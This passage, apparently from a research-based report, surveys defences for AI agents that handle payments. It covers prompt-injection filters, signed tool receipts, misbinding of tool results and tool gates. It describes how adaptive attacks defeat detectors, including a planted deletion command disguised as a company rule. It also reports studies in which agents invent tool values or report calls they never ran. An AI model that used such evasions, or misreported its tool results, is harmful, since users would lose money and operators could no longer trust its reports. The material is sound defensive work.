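- Two defences changed only the prompt, by marking some of the text or by repeating the user's request after the untrusted data. The benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against them, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time.
- MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist planted commands, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo. The search raised it to 96%.
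- Three input classifiers, from Protect AI, Meta and Google, failed against more than 90% of attacks. A fourth, PIGuard, failed against 71%.
- MELON failed against 76% of attacks when the attacker didn't know how it worked, and 95% when he did. The informed attacker simply told the agent to ignore the command if its task was to summarise a file.

Many of the successful texts weren't obviously malicious. One that got past Protect AI's classifier presented deleting a file as a company rule for rescheduling meetings. The text still told the agent to do something, but the invented rule made the deletion seem part of the user's task. An attacker who has to hide a command from a filter therefore has good reason to make it look like false data.

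The automated search could try thousands of texts and, against the classifiers, received a confidence score after each attempt. The thief in the invoice case would have neither advantage. The results therefore show that a determined attacker can break the defences, but give little indication of how often ordinary criminals would succeed. However, the human competitors had much less feedback than the search, and collectively they succeeded in every case in a selected set, compared with 69% for the search.

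Combining filters might make attacks harder, since an attacker has to get past all of them at once. Munirathinam reports some support for this from prompt-shield, his own open-source detector. Twenty attacks designed to evade one of its components all succeeded, but the full set of detectors caught all twenty. However, the attacks weren't designed to evade the other detectors. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to combinations of filters and still got through.

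Munirathinam also tested prompt-shield, with its trained classifier turned off, on 50 computer-generated business documents, 30 of which contained commands in the same polite tone as the surrounding text. It caught 22 of the 30 and raised false alarms on two of the 20 clean documents. One component, which looks for sudden changes in writing style, caught none of the 30, although it had caught every attack in an earlier test that Munirathinam designed. The sample is small and he was testing his own tool, but if the false-alarm rate held, an accounts department that received 200 clean emails a day would get about 20 false alarms.

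### Developers' latest figures

Developers have made real progress against planted commands since then. The most detailed recent figures come from the system cards that Anthropic publishes with its models. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes results from July's card for Claude Opus 5 on a general benchmark of injection attacks. They give the probability that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts:

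| Model | Attack success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 20.8% |

The rate for Opus 5 on a single attempt was 0.2%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* adds that no attack succeeded in 129 test scenarios with a browser agent. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described the new model as similar to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test the company reported. All these results predate Anthropic's newest models, which the company announced on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

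The number of attempts matters because an attacker can send more than one email. If each attempt had the same independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts would be

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that very strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, the rates for ten and 100 attempts would be about 38% and 99%. The real rates rise more slowly, probably because some test cases resist nearly every attack while others fail easily. Even so, a filter that stops 95% of single attempts offers little protection against someone who can keep trying.

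Results also depend heavily on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. For the later Opus 4.8, VentureBeat gave a single-attempt rate of 7.03% in coding, which safeguards cut to 2.09%. Opus 4.8 faced an adaptive attack tool from the security company Gray Swan, so the two coding figures may not be comparable, and the higher rate probably doesn't mean the newer model is less secure when coding.

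None of these figures measures how well the models resist false data. When developers and testers measure prompt injection, they usually mean planted commands. For example, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) define indirect prompt injection in terms of adversarial instructions in their report on a large public competition that involved several AI companies and the British and American governments' AI institutes. GPT-5.2's results on AgentDojo show that a model's rate for planted commands may reveal little about its rate for false data.

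A low rate on one benchmark may not hold for every kind of planted command. Opus 5 did best on the benchmark in the table above, but in Edelman and colleagues' role-spoofing test it failed to distinguish commands in a tool result from the user's own.

### Why filters are still worth having

Filters are easier to add and run than most of the alternatives. A company can add an input classifier without retraining its model or writing detailed rules for every tool. Munirathinam's program generated and scanned its 50 test documents in under 13 seconds on ordinary hardware. Nasr and colleagues broke every detector they tested, but still recommend detectors as a limited part of a wider defence because they stop some unsophisticated attacks.

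Filters can also greatly reduce the number of attacks that succeed. Anthropic tested its browser agents against an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts in each environment. With Claude Opus 4.5, 8.0% of attacks succeeded against the model alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. If an attacker needs dozens of attempts, the failed ones can also reveal the attack. Prompt-shield tracks near misses from each source and becomes stricter after a run of them. In a test, after ten suspicious messages that fell below its alarm threshold, it blocked a later message it would otherwise have allowed.

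Some harms involve no tool call. Munirathinam lists three goals an attacker might have: to obtain the developer's hidden instructions, to make the agent use a tool without authority, or to make it produce content the operator has forbidden. A check on tool calls can address only the second, since an ordinary reply can achieve the other two. A text filter can at least examine that reply and the message that prompted it, although prompt-shield caught only one of the six attempts to obtain hidden instructions among the 50 business documents.

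## Checking that a tool result is real, current and correct

Text filters can't tell the thief's account number from a real one. The accounts agent can rely on a lookup only if three things are true: the supplier register returned this result; the result belongs to this invoice, and nothing relevant has changed since the lookup; and the account number in it is the supplier's. With good records, ordinary software can check the first two quite well, but not the third.

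### Records and signed receipts

The runtime can keep its own list of the tools it called, the arguments it passed and the data the tools returned. If the context seems to contain a register lookup that isn't on the list, the lookup never happened. This check would expose the fake lookup record in the thief's email. A plain list is enough as long as the same runtime writes and checks it, and nobody else can edit it.

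Signatures become useful when results leave the runtime's control, for example because the user's browser stores the conversation. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes a system called NabaOS that creates a signed receipt for every tool call. After running the tool, the runtime computes a digest of the arguments and another of the raw output. (A digest is a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes.) It then computes a signature:

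$$s = \mathrm{HMAC}_k(\text{receipt number} \,\|\, \text{tool name} \,\|\, H(x) \,\|\, H(r) \,\|\, t)$$

Here $x$ stands for the arguments, $r$ for the output, $H$ for the digest function, $t$ for the time and $k$ for a secret key. HMAC is a standard way to produce signatures that only someone with the key can create or check. The runtime holds the key, and the model sees only the tool's output and the receipt number. To check a stored result, the runtime recomputes the digests and the signature. If someone changes the account number, the digest no longer matches, and they can't make a new signature without the key.

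A signature protects only the fields that go into it. Basu's receipts also hold a count of the results and some facts taken from the output, such as a sender's name. Basu states that changing the count would invalidate the signature, but the paper's formula includes neither the count nor the facts. Someone who could edit stored receipts could therefore change both, and the verifier would detect this only if it recomputed them from the signed output. The formula also leaves out the task and the session, so the signature alone can't show that a result belongs to the current conversation. NabaOS relies on a separate list of receipts for each session to show that.

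HMAC uses the same key for signing and checking, so anyone who can check a receipt could also forge one. A company that wants an outside auditor to check its receipts needs public-key signatures, which are made with a private key and checked with a public key that can't sign. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026), a study of agents that pass requirements to one another, adds that a signature made with a shared key can't show which agent signed. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) describes public-key receipts issued by a separate program that keeps the keys away from the tool server. These receipts record whether the tool ran, whether it succeeded, any error code and, optionally, the session.

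A company has to apply such checks to everything that enters the context. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) points out that fake tool outputs still get through if the company signs only the agent's memory. Signatures also don't catch errors made before signing. In the experiments in *Signed but Not Safe*, verification rejected all 171 records that the researchers had tampered with after signing, but accepted all 129 that already contained an error when the software signed them.

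### Agents that report values no tool returned

A receipt shows what the tool returned, but the agent may report something else. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested what a model does when its tool returns nothing usable. They asked the model for exact values that only the tool could supply, such as an account balance, and forced it to call the tool. The tool then failed in one of eight ways. Two returned an error status, and the other six returned the status "ok" although the value was missing, redacted, corrupted or out of date.

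They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash a prompt like the ones companies use, which told it to base its answer on the value the tool returned. The model answered dishonestly in 97 of 688 cases (14.1%). In 96 of those, it presented a value that the tool's output didn't support, and in the other it refused and invented a reason.

The model never answered dishonestly when the tool returned an error status, but it did so in about 19% of cases on average when the tool failed but returned an "ok" status. The rate ranged from 3.5% when the output broke off before the value to 45.3% when a redaction mark replaced the value. Sethi and colleagues suggest having the tool or the runtime turn every empty or redacted result into an explicit error, but they haven't tested this.

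The researchers tested an addition to the prompt that required the model to write, before its answer, whether the retrieval had succeeded. Dishonest answers fell to 0.87%. But every call in the test failed, so the results don't show how often this addition would lead a model to reject good data. The main figures also come from one older model. Three other models, which were given only part of the test, showed the same pattern at different rates.

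Some agents report a tool result without running the tool. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested 13 mostly older models for this, using simulated calendar, weather and medical tools. The share of runs with an invented result ranged from zero for GPT-4o to 42.5% for Hermes 3, a small open model. Invented results occurred largely because the runtime let the model write a tool call and a final answer in the same response, then accepted the answer without running the call. A runtime that waits for the tool's result before accepting an answer would prevent most of these cases. One that keeps a list of its calls could detect the others, because the list would contain no matching call.

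Basu tested how well receipts expose such errors. NabaOS prompts the model to name a receipt for each factual claim, and ordinary code compares the two. The test used 1,200 agent responses with planted errors and 600 clean ones. The system caught 94.2% of references to calls that never happened and 89.1% of wrong facts, with false alarms on 4% of the clean responses. Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91%, which is hard to reconcile with the separate rates for the six kinds of error. Each kind had 200 cases, so the overall rate should equal the average of those rates, which is 87%. Since the errors were artificial, the figures are at best a rough guide to performance on real ones.

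Receipts would also miss some of the answers that Sethi and colleagues counted as fabrications. If a tool returns corrupted characters and the model reports them as the account balance, the answer matches the receipt. The runtime has to check separately that the output could be a balance.

Comparing ordinary prose with tool records is also error-prone. Gurram tested a monitor with a rule that withheld any answer containing a number that appeared in no tool result. With GPT-4o-mini, the rule withheld 62 answers. By the study's rough scoring, only 24% of these were wrong, compared with 56% of all answers. The rule had treated list numbers and parts of dates as invented values. The accounts agent is easier to check because the account number is a separate field in its transfer call, so code can compare it exactly with the receipt.

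### Genuine results in the wrong context

Suppose the accounts agent is handling two invoices at once. The runtime looks up supplier A but delivers the result to the task that pays supplier B. The receipt is valid and the account number is supplier A's, but the agent sends supplier A the money owed to supplier B.

Zhi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, call this misbinding. Let $r_s$ be a result that a tool really produced and nobody has altered, and let $C_s$ be the context that produced it. By context they mean the task, the state of the outside world and the point that the work has reached. The function $\mathcal{B}(r, C)$ equals 1 if result $r$ is correctly bound to context $C$, and 0 if it isn't. A result is correctly bound where it originates:

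$$\mathcal{B}(r_s, C_s) = 1$$

Misbinding occurs when an agent uses the same result in a context $C_t$ where the binding no longer holds:

$$\mathcal{B}(r_s, C_t) = 0$$

The second context may be the same task an hour later, so a result can become invalid without ever leaving its task. Zhi and colleagues built a benchmark, ReplayBench, around four kinds of misbinding. In the invoice case, they would look like this:

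- **Wrong object:** the agent pays supplier B using the lookup for supplier A.
- **Stale context:** the supplier changes banks after the lookup, and the agent pays the old account.
- **Duplicate effect:** the agent has already paid, but a result from before the payment comes back and leads it to pay again.
- **Wrong order:** a result from before the cancellation of an invoice arrives after it, and the agent pays.

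These failures can happen without an attacker. Agent software stores results in caches and queues, and restores them when it resumes interrupted work. Zhi and colleagues cite a flaw that could send correct responses to the wrong clients. The flaw was in a software kit for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

In the main experiment, the researchers took a genuine result that an agent had obtained in one task and delivered it unchanged in another task about a different object. They ran eight models in three agent frameworks on seven kinds of work, including banking and email, with ten attempts at each combination. A separate program checked whether the agent had left the simulated systems in a wrong state, which happened in 64.9% of attempts on average. The rate was 1.9% for Claude Opus 5, 21.9% for Qwen3.8-Max, 87.6% for GPT-5.5 and 96.7% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.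 The choice of framework made little difference.

These rates may well exaggerate the danger in ordinary use. In one email request that the paper prints, the user told the agent to verify attachment B, but said it could act on an approved item already visible in the session if the check was still running. An agent that sent attachment A was arguably doing what the user had allowed.

In matched email and file-sharing tests, DeepSeek-V4-Pro never obeyed commands that researchers added to a tool result, but it always acted on an unaltered result from the wrong task.

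The other kinds of misbinding are harder for a model to detect because the result concerns the right object. In the file-sharing tests, Qwen3.8-Max never acted on a result about the wrong file, but it failed every time the result was about the right file and was stale, already used or out of order. Most of the other models also failed every time in these cases.

Giving the model more information helped only partly. When the researchers included the age and version of a very old result, GPT-5.5's error rate fell from 100% to 60%. When they told it that someone had revoked the earlier authorisation, the rate fell to 20%. The fields that would have prevented these errors work much better when code outside the model compares them. Zhi and colleagues tested three such checks:

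| Check | What the code compares | When it intervenes |
|---|---|---|
| Call ID | The call that produced the result and the call now waiting for one | Before the model sees the result |
| One-time ticket | The ticket's session, and whether anyone has used it | Before the action runs |
| State version | The object's version at the lookup and its version now | Before the action runs |

In tests with GPT-5.5 on email and file sharing, each check prevented every wrong final state and blocked no legitimate actions. The researchers also tested matching only the object's ID, which stopped the wrong-object errors but allowed a duplicate action in every attempt.

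The three checks differ more in practice than these results suggest. A call ID protects the result only during delivery. If the supplier changes banks between the lookup and the payment, the IDs still match and an unused ticket is still valid. A version number would reveal the change if the register updates it whenever somebody edits the supplier's entry. For the invoice, the runtime should sign the call ID, the session, the supplier's ID and the register version together, and record which results it has already used for a payment.

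The code should also compare the arguments the model wrote with the arguments the tool received. After the model wrote the agent's first call, Gurram replaced one argument, for example changing London to Manchester. The tool then returned a genuine result about the wrong thing. Across seven models, wrong answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%, and it was rare for a model to detect the problem and repeat the call correctly. Comparing the two sets of arguments would have revealed every substitution.

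### Genuine results with false content

A result can come from the right tool, in the right task and at the right time, and still be false. *When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) studied how agents cope with false results using ToxicBench, a set of small data-analysis tasks. For example, a user asks which store had the highest revenue. The tool reads the table correctly, but a program between the tool and the agent swaps the store's name for another. The call reports success and the amount is right. The table doesn't change, so an agent can find the correct store by rereading the rows. Each agent does every task once with the real result and once with the false one.

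ToxicBench has 131 tasks. Tao and Yin first ran them all with fixed scripts instead of agents. In 119 tasks, the false result clearly changed the conclusion, and in all 119 a script could recover the right answer from the raw data if only one result had been false. They then tested GPT-5.4-mini in three agent frameworks on the 118 tasks that use a single table:

| Framework | Correct with real results | Correct with a false result | Adopted the false value without checking | Recovered after noticing or checking |
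|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 99% | 67% | 38% | 33% |
| smolagents | 98% | 59% | 53% | 15% |
| AutoGen | 92% | 66% | 27% | 32% |

The last two columns count only the runs in which a false result reached the agent, which were about three quarters of runs in smolagents and 86% in the other two. The rest of those runs ended in other ways, such as with a correct answer without any check.

Agents were worst at checking results that looked complete. Across GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6-35B, agents gathered new evidence in only 17 to 21% of runs when a total, ranking or label was wrong, compared with 67% when the tool returned an outdated description of the data. When given false results, the stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, still answered 78% of the numerical tasks correctly, compared with 49% for GPT-5.4-mini.

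Tao and Yin also tried three ways of giving an agent a second attempt, this time with Claude Haiku 4.5. With a single attempt, it answered 89% of tasks correctly despite the false results. Starting again from the beginning and keeping the second answer raised this to 100%, but increased the average time from 17 to 36 seconds. Explicit instructions to verify did no better than starting again. Accuracy was 90% when the second attempt was given the first answer and asked to check the data, and 97% in a version with a checklist of possible errors.

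Starting again worked so well at least partly because the program falsified only one result per task, so the second attempt could read correct data. In a smaller test on public datasets, the researchers controlled what the second attempt saw. With correct data, all 48 fresh attempts succeeded, as did 47 of 48 reviews of the first attempt. When the false value replaced every copy of the right one, all 96 fresh attempts and reviews failed. In another test, the program could falsify results repeatedly. The scoring software found 101 runs in which the agent checked the result and still gave the false answer. In 78 of them, every relevant check had also returned false data.

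The tables were artificial and typically had fewer than ten rows, so the rates may not hold for a real supplier register. The basic result should hold anywhere, though, because an agent that queries the same faulty source twice learns nothing about whether the source is right.

### Why a second source has to be independent

A fresh lookup can correct a result that someone altered on its way to the agent, but not an error in the register itself. The agent needs a source independent of the register to correct that kind of error. Tao and Yin acknowledge that none of their tasks offered one, so ToxicBench can't measure how much such a source would help.

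A simple calculation gives some idea. Let $s$ be the chance that the register's entry is wrong and $e$ the chance that a tool misreads a correct entry. If two tools read the same register and fail independently of each other, the chance that both return a wrong number is

$$s + (1-s)e^2$$

If each tool reads its own independent source, with the same error rates, the chance is

$$\left(s + (1-s)e\right)^2$$

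If, for illustration, $s$ and $e$ are both 1%, the chance is about 1.01% with a shared register and 0.04% with independent sources. When the register is shared, the second tool almost eliminates the risk from misreading but does not reduce the risk from the register. The calculation covers only accidents, so it does not account for a thief who defeats the comparison by putting his number into both sources.

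Basu proposes independent checks for when the runtime can't see an agent's internal tool calls. Software fetches every web page the agent cites, repeats the agent's calculations and, for important claims, consults another source. If the agent reports a closing share price of $150 and a separate financial service gives $148.50, the software flags the difference. These checks add 200 to 500 milliseconds, a delay that matters far less than a misdirected payment.

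In the invoice case, suppose the thief wrote to the company last week, posing as the supplier, and an employee entered his account number in the register. Today the agent looks up the supplier, and the runtime signs a receipt. The signature is valid, the call ID matches, the register hasn't changed since the lookup, and the account number in the transfer matches the one in the receipt. The payment passes every check on the record but goes to the thief, because the register entry is false. *RAILS* (2026), a proposal for settling transactions between commercial agents, likewise notes that a signed record of tool calls can be good evidence of where data came from without showing that the agent met its obligation.

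A second lookup would return the thief's number again. So would a different tool, such as a finance dashboard, that copies its data from the register. The company needs evidence from before the change, such as the signed contract or the bank's own record of an earlier payment that the supplier confirmed receiving. An employee could also call the supplier on a phone number that didn't come from the thief's message. If the contract and the register show different numbers, the agent still can't tell fraud from a genuine change of bank, so it should hold the payment and show both to someone who can find out.

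## Checking each call before the tool runs

A false account number in the agent's context does no harm until the runtime carries out a transfer. A tool gate is code that receives each tool call from the model and decides whether the tool may run. For example, the gate can use the company's records to decide whether this agent may send 4,800 euros to this account now, without having to work out what misled the model.

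### The steps of a tool gate

For the transfer, a gate could work like this:

1. Look up the tool's name in the company's list of tools. If the name isn't there, refuse the call.
2. Compare the arguments with the tool's signature, which declares the arguments it accepts and the type and range of each. Refuse the call if an argument is missing, undeclared or malformed.
3. Take the requester's identity from the authenticated session, here the clerk's login. Never take it from an argument, because the model writes the arguments.
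4. Compare the concrete values with the company's policy. The agent may pay up to 1,000 euros without approval, and up to 10,000 euros with a finance manager's approval.
5. Read the current records directly. Get the supplier's account number from the register, and check that the invoice exists, is unpaid and is for 4,800 euros.
6. Allow the call, refuse it, or hold it for a person's approval. Refuse any call that no rule covers or that a check fails to evaluate.
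7. Run the same parsed call that passed the checks, and record the call, the decision and the result.

Suppose the thief's email has led the model to propose his account number. At step 5, the gate compares that number with the supplier's number in the register, finds that they differ and refuses the payment before anyone asks the finance manager to approve it. The check works only if the register is correct. The company could also remove the account number from the transfer tool's arguments. The model would then name only the supplier and the invoice, and ordinary code would fill in the account.

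The first two steps are needed because models do call tools that don't exist. Iyer (2026), in *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents*, gave ten hosted models prompts designed to provoke such mistakes and recorded 322 invented or malformed calls. Models invented a tool 34 times when they wrote their calls as plain JSON, but only three times through an interface built to restrict them to the declared tools. Checking names and signatures was certain to reject all 322 calls, because Iyer had identified the mistakes with the same list of tools. These two steps come first because a later check that looks up a tool's risk or spending limit finds nothing if the tool doesn't exist. They can't detect a well-formed call with the wrong contents, such as one containing the thief's account number.

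Step 3 protects the rule that the finance manager can't approve her own requests. If the transfer tool had an argument for the requester's name, a planted email could lead the model to enter someone else's name. AWS advises developers to connect its agent gateway to the company's identity provider through OAuth, so the caller's identity doesn't depend on anything the model writes. OAuth is a standard for login tokens that software can verify.

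### What happens when a check fails

A gate can have the right rules and still allow a forbidden call. One example comes from ScopeGate, a tool gate that Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, built for agents that handle payments and similar tasks. Most programming languages have a special value called NaN, for "not a number", and any test of whether it is greater than another number comes out false. An early version of ScopeGate refused amounts above a ceiling, so NaN passed. The repaired version allows an amount $a$ only if it is an ordinary finite number and

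$$0 \le a \le c$$

where $c$ is the ceiling. ScopeGate now also refuses the call if an error occurs during any check.

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) uses the opposite default in a customer-service benchmark. If a gate crashes, the call goes ahead, so that faulty gate code doesn't block legitimate work. That is reasonable in a benchmark, where a mistake causes one failed task, but in an accounts department it would give a thief a reason to look for inputs that crash the gate.

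A failed check can also let a call through without the developer having chosen that default. The Agentic AI Foundation describes a gateway for agent tools in which a "deny" rule doesn't reject a request if the rule fails to evaluate. The gateway's documentation recommends "allow" or "require" rules where a failure must block the call. Some of the gateway's rules may check only the first part of a long request, so they can miss a forbidden value later in it.

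Step 7 guards against a similar gap. If the gate checks one copy of a call and the tool interprets another, the amount or account the tool uses can differ from the one the gate checked. The records can also change between the check and the payment. The version check that Zhi and colleagues tested would detect this if the tool compared versions as part of the payment.

A gate protects only the calls that pass through it. Mellafe Zuvic says ScopeGate can be placed inside the application, in a separate program on the same machine, or in a central gateway. Any of the three works if every call with side effects must pass through the gate. A gate placed directly in front of the tool would also check the forged calls that Ingber and Ivgi managed to run without the model.

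### Offering a tool and authorising a call

Agent software usually lets a developer choose which tools the model can call. This limit is useful because an agent without a transfer tool can't pay anybody. But the accounts agent needs its transfer tool, and giving it the tool doesn't specify which payments it may make.

Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of three widely used products to see whether they make the second decision. LangChain and its companion LangGraph, toolkits for building agents, look up the tool the model has named, usually check the form of the arguments, and run the tool. LlamaIndex, another toolkit, looks up the name and passes the model's arguments to the tool. The Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe, limits the kinds of action an agent can take, and the Stripe key sets further limits. Within those limits, the toolkit forwards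 the amount, customer and other details the model supplies.

By default, none of the three products checks a call's concrete values against a policy and refuses the call if the check fails. Mellafe Zuvic doesn't call this a vulnerability, because the products leave developers to add that check. The audit covers only the default behavior of particular versions of the public code, so Stripe's own servers may do more.

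In a demonstration, a LangChain setup ran a predetermined tool call that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's on a simulated payment service. The call was correctly formed, and the setup had no rule about which account it could contain. ScopeGate refused the identical call because the attacker's account was not on its list of verified accounts.

Routing tools through a central gateway doesn't by itself supply such a rule. *GatewayBench* (2026) compares gateways for tools that use the Model Context Protocol. Even on gateways that have the agent discover tools in stages, attacks through a planted tool succeeded in about 20% to 41% of cases with GPT-5.4, depending on the gateway. With GPT-5.1, the rate on these gateways was about 21%, but the agent completed fewer than half of its ordinary tasks. It probably failed at the attacker's tasks for the same reason it failed at ordinary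 ones.

### Gates under attack

Mellafe Zuvic also measured how often models attempt a forbidden call when planted text presents it as part of the user's task. The average was 60.3% across 12 cheaper models of the kind a company might use for high volumes of work, compared with 18.9% across 15 flagship models. Individual models ranged from GPT-4o-mini, which attempted the call every time, to a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which never did. A company that picks a cheap model for routine payments may therefore depend heavily on its gate.

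ScopeGate refused all 48 calls designed to evade it, including calls with altered account names, odd number formats or missing safeguards against duplicate payments. In another test, a language model acting as the attacker had 40 tries to get past ScopeGate and received the reason for each refusal. ScopeGate refused all 29 of its unauthorised calls. In a separate test, ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls.

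These results come from the gate's own developer, and in the payment tests the verified list held a single account. Ordinary code can easily compare a proposed account with a fixed list. But a real company has hundreds of suppliers who sometimes change banks, so most of the difficulty is in keeping the list correct.

Other gates look for signs of an attack in the call itself. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes one that extracts all the text from a call's arguments, including deeply nested text, and compares it with 22 patterns for database attacks, access to password files and similar dangers. The gate then applies the operator's own rules. It blocks calls that break a rule and holds other high-risk calls for a person to review, while the agent waits. It signs a record of every decision, and each record includes a digest of the previous one, so later edits to any entry can be detected.

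Aegis blocked all 48 attacks that the researchers assembled from known techniques. It wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%), all of them legitimate database queries containing "or". The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with the seconds a model takes to respond. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the patterns may miss new kinds of attack. They would also miss the thief's payment, because an ordinary transfer to the wrong account contains nothing suspicious. To catch it, the operator would have to add a rule about accounts.

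*Guarded Tool-Using LLM Agents for Incident Response* compares gates of different strength in simulated computer outages. Attackers plant commands in tickets, logs and tool results, hoping the agent will run them while it repairs the system. The full design can block a call, turn it into a dry run that changes nothing, or pass it to a person. The study covers 2,250 runs across five incidents, four kinds of planted command and nine versions of the agent.

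| Configuration | Rate at which planted commands ran |
|---|---|
| No gate | 0.640 |
| Policy rules and schema checks only | 0.040 |
| Full design | 0.000 |

The full design also reduced the spread of damage, as measured by the simulator, from 0.736 to 0.145. But fixing an incident took 4.7 steps, compared with 2.4 without a gate, and that delay could do harm during a real outage.

The researchers used a script in place of a language model, so that differences between the runs would come from the gate. The 0.640 therefore reflects how they wrote the script and doesn't estimate how often the attacks would succeed against a real agent. In *OpenSec* (2026), another incident-response simulator, real models followed planted commands that fitted their context in 15 to 25% of cases. The drop from 0.040 to 0.000 is more informative. Some of the commands that arrived in tool results were in the right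 form and broke no rule, so the simpler gate let them run.

Mistakes in a test can make a gate look better or worse than it is. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) re-examines a reported attack success rate of 62.8% for the small model Llama 3.1 8B. After the test software was corrected, the rate was 0% even without a defence. The original figure came largely from attacks that never reached the model and from faulty scoring. A gate tested with the original software could have appeared to stop attacks that didn't exist.

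### Gates and honest mistakes

Agents also break rules without an attacker. Reddy and colleagues used τ²-bench, a benchmark that simulates airline customer service. The agent receives the airline's policy as text, but the booking tools carry out any well-formed call, even one that cancels a ticket the policy makes non-refundable. In 78% of its failures, an agent running GPT-4o-mini left the database in the wrong state without producing an error message, so neither the agent nor anyone reading its report would notice.

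The researchers wrote four gates that read the database but never change it. One checks whether a booking is eligible for cancellation, two check changes to baggage and passenger numbers, and the last stops the agent from editing a record it hasn't read. When a gate refuses a call, it gives the agent a reason, so the agent can try something else.

Over 50 tasks with five attempts each, the gates raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repeat with 15 new attempts per task gave nearly the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. In the first run, 25 of the 31 additional successes came from the 26 tasks in which a gate refused at least one call, which is where gains should appear if the gates caused them. The share of tasks that the agent completed in all five attempts rose from 8.0% to 26.0%.

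In one task that closely resembles a false-data attack, the user gives false information to obtain a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with the cancellation gate handled the task correctly in all 16 attempts, while those without it succeeded at most once in 16. The gate reads the booking record, so the user's false claims don't affect its decision.

The cancellation gate was right in all 161 of its refusals, but the baggage gate was right in only 2 of 42. Reddy and colleagues attribute almost all of the improvement to the cancellation gate. They also tested removing gates one at a time from a set of five, and the results fit that claim poorly, since the success rate fell by only about two points without the cancellation gate. It rose when they removed any of the other four. A company has to check each gate against real cases because a plausible rule can do more harm than good.

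Refusing a bad call doesn't complete the task. In one task, the agent kept getting the same refusal and failed all five attempts. The researchers knew the 50 test tasks when they wrote the gates, so the gains might be smaller on new tasks. They also tried gates in a retail benchmark whose tools already enforce most of the rules. The success rate fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, a difference that could be chance, though a bug in one gate explains much of it.

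A stronger model still needs such gates, but less often. In 43 of 250 runs, GPT-5.2 attempted at least one call that the gates refused. Its success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6% with the gates, but the researchers ran this comparison only once.

### Turning a written policy into rules

Writing gates by hand takes time. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a system that converts a company's existing written policy into rules for a gate. A person first defines a fixed set of conditions the gate can test, such as whether the user has confirmed a change. A language model then matches sentences in the policy to those conditions and to tools. After that, the gate makes each decision without a model, in a few microseconds. It uses only facts from tool results and the user's own messages, so the agent can't get a call approved by claiming that the user agreed.

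The model's first drafts contained serious mistakes. It turned a sentence about authenticating customers at the start of a conversation into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication. Another draft rule required the user's confirmation just to look up a flight. Checks written in ordinary code found such defects in 37% of the draft airline rules and 13% of the draft retail rules. In a separate test with these checks turned off, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not work.

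A rule can also work as written but misrepresent the policy. A telecom policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the system turned this into a ban on requesting payment for overdue bills. Yu and colleagues caught the mistake by replaying the rule on past conversations, where it would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs. They didn't catch a smaller error in the airline rules. The policy bars changes to basic economy flights but allows cabin upgrades, and the gate refused both.

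Even so, the finished rules sharply reduced violations on the same airline and retail benchmarks. The researchers counted violations with a separate, hand-written set of rules:

| Benchmark | Data-changing calls that broke policy, no gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 66.3% | 2.6% |
| Retail | 30.8% | 6.9% |

The airline agent's violation rate without a gate falls to 36.8% under a looser reading of the policy, in which one confirmation can cover several announced changes. With the gate, the agent made only a third as many changes but completed slightly more tasks. In retail, about half of the remaining violations concerned two clauses that the system had never turned into rules.

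### Attacks that a policy gate still admits

Yu and colleagues also tested the gate on AgentDojo. The benchmark has no written policies, so they wrote a one-page policy for each of its four settings. The agent ran on Gemma 4, an open model with 26 billion parameters.

| Setting | Attack success, no gate | Attack success, gate | Benign utility, no gate | Benign utility, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
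| Banking | 46.5% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Slack (team messaging) | 70.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Workspace | 7.3% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |

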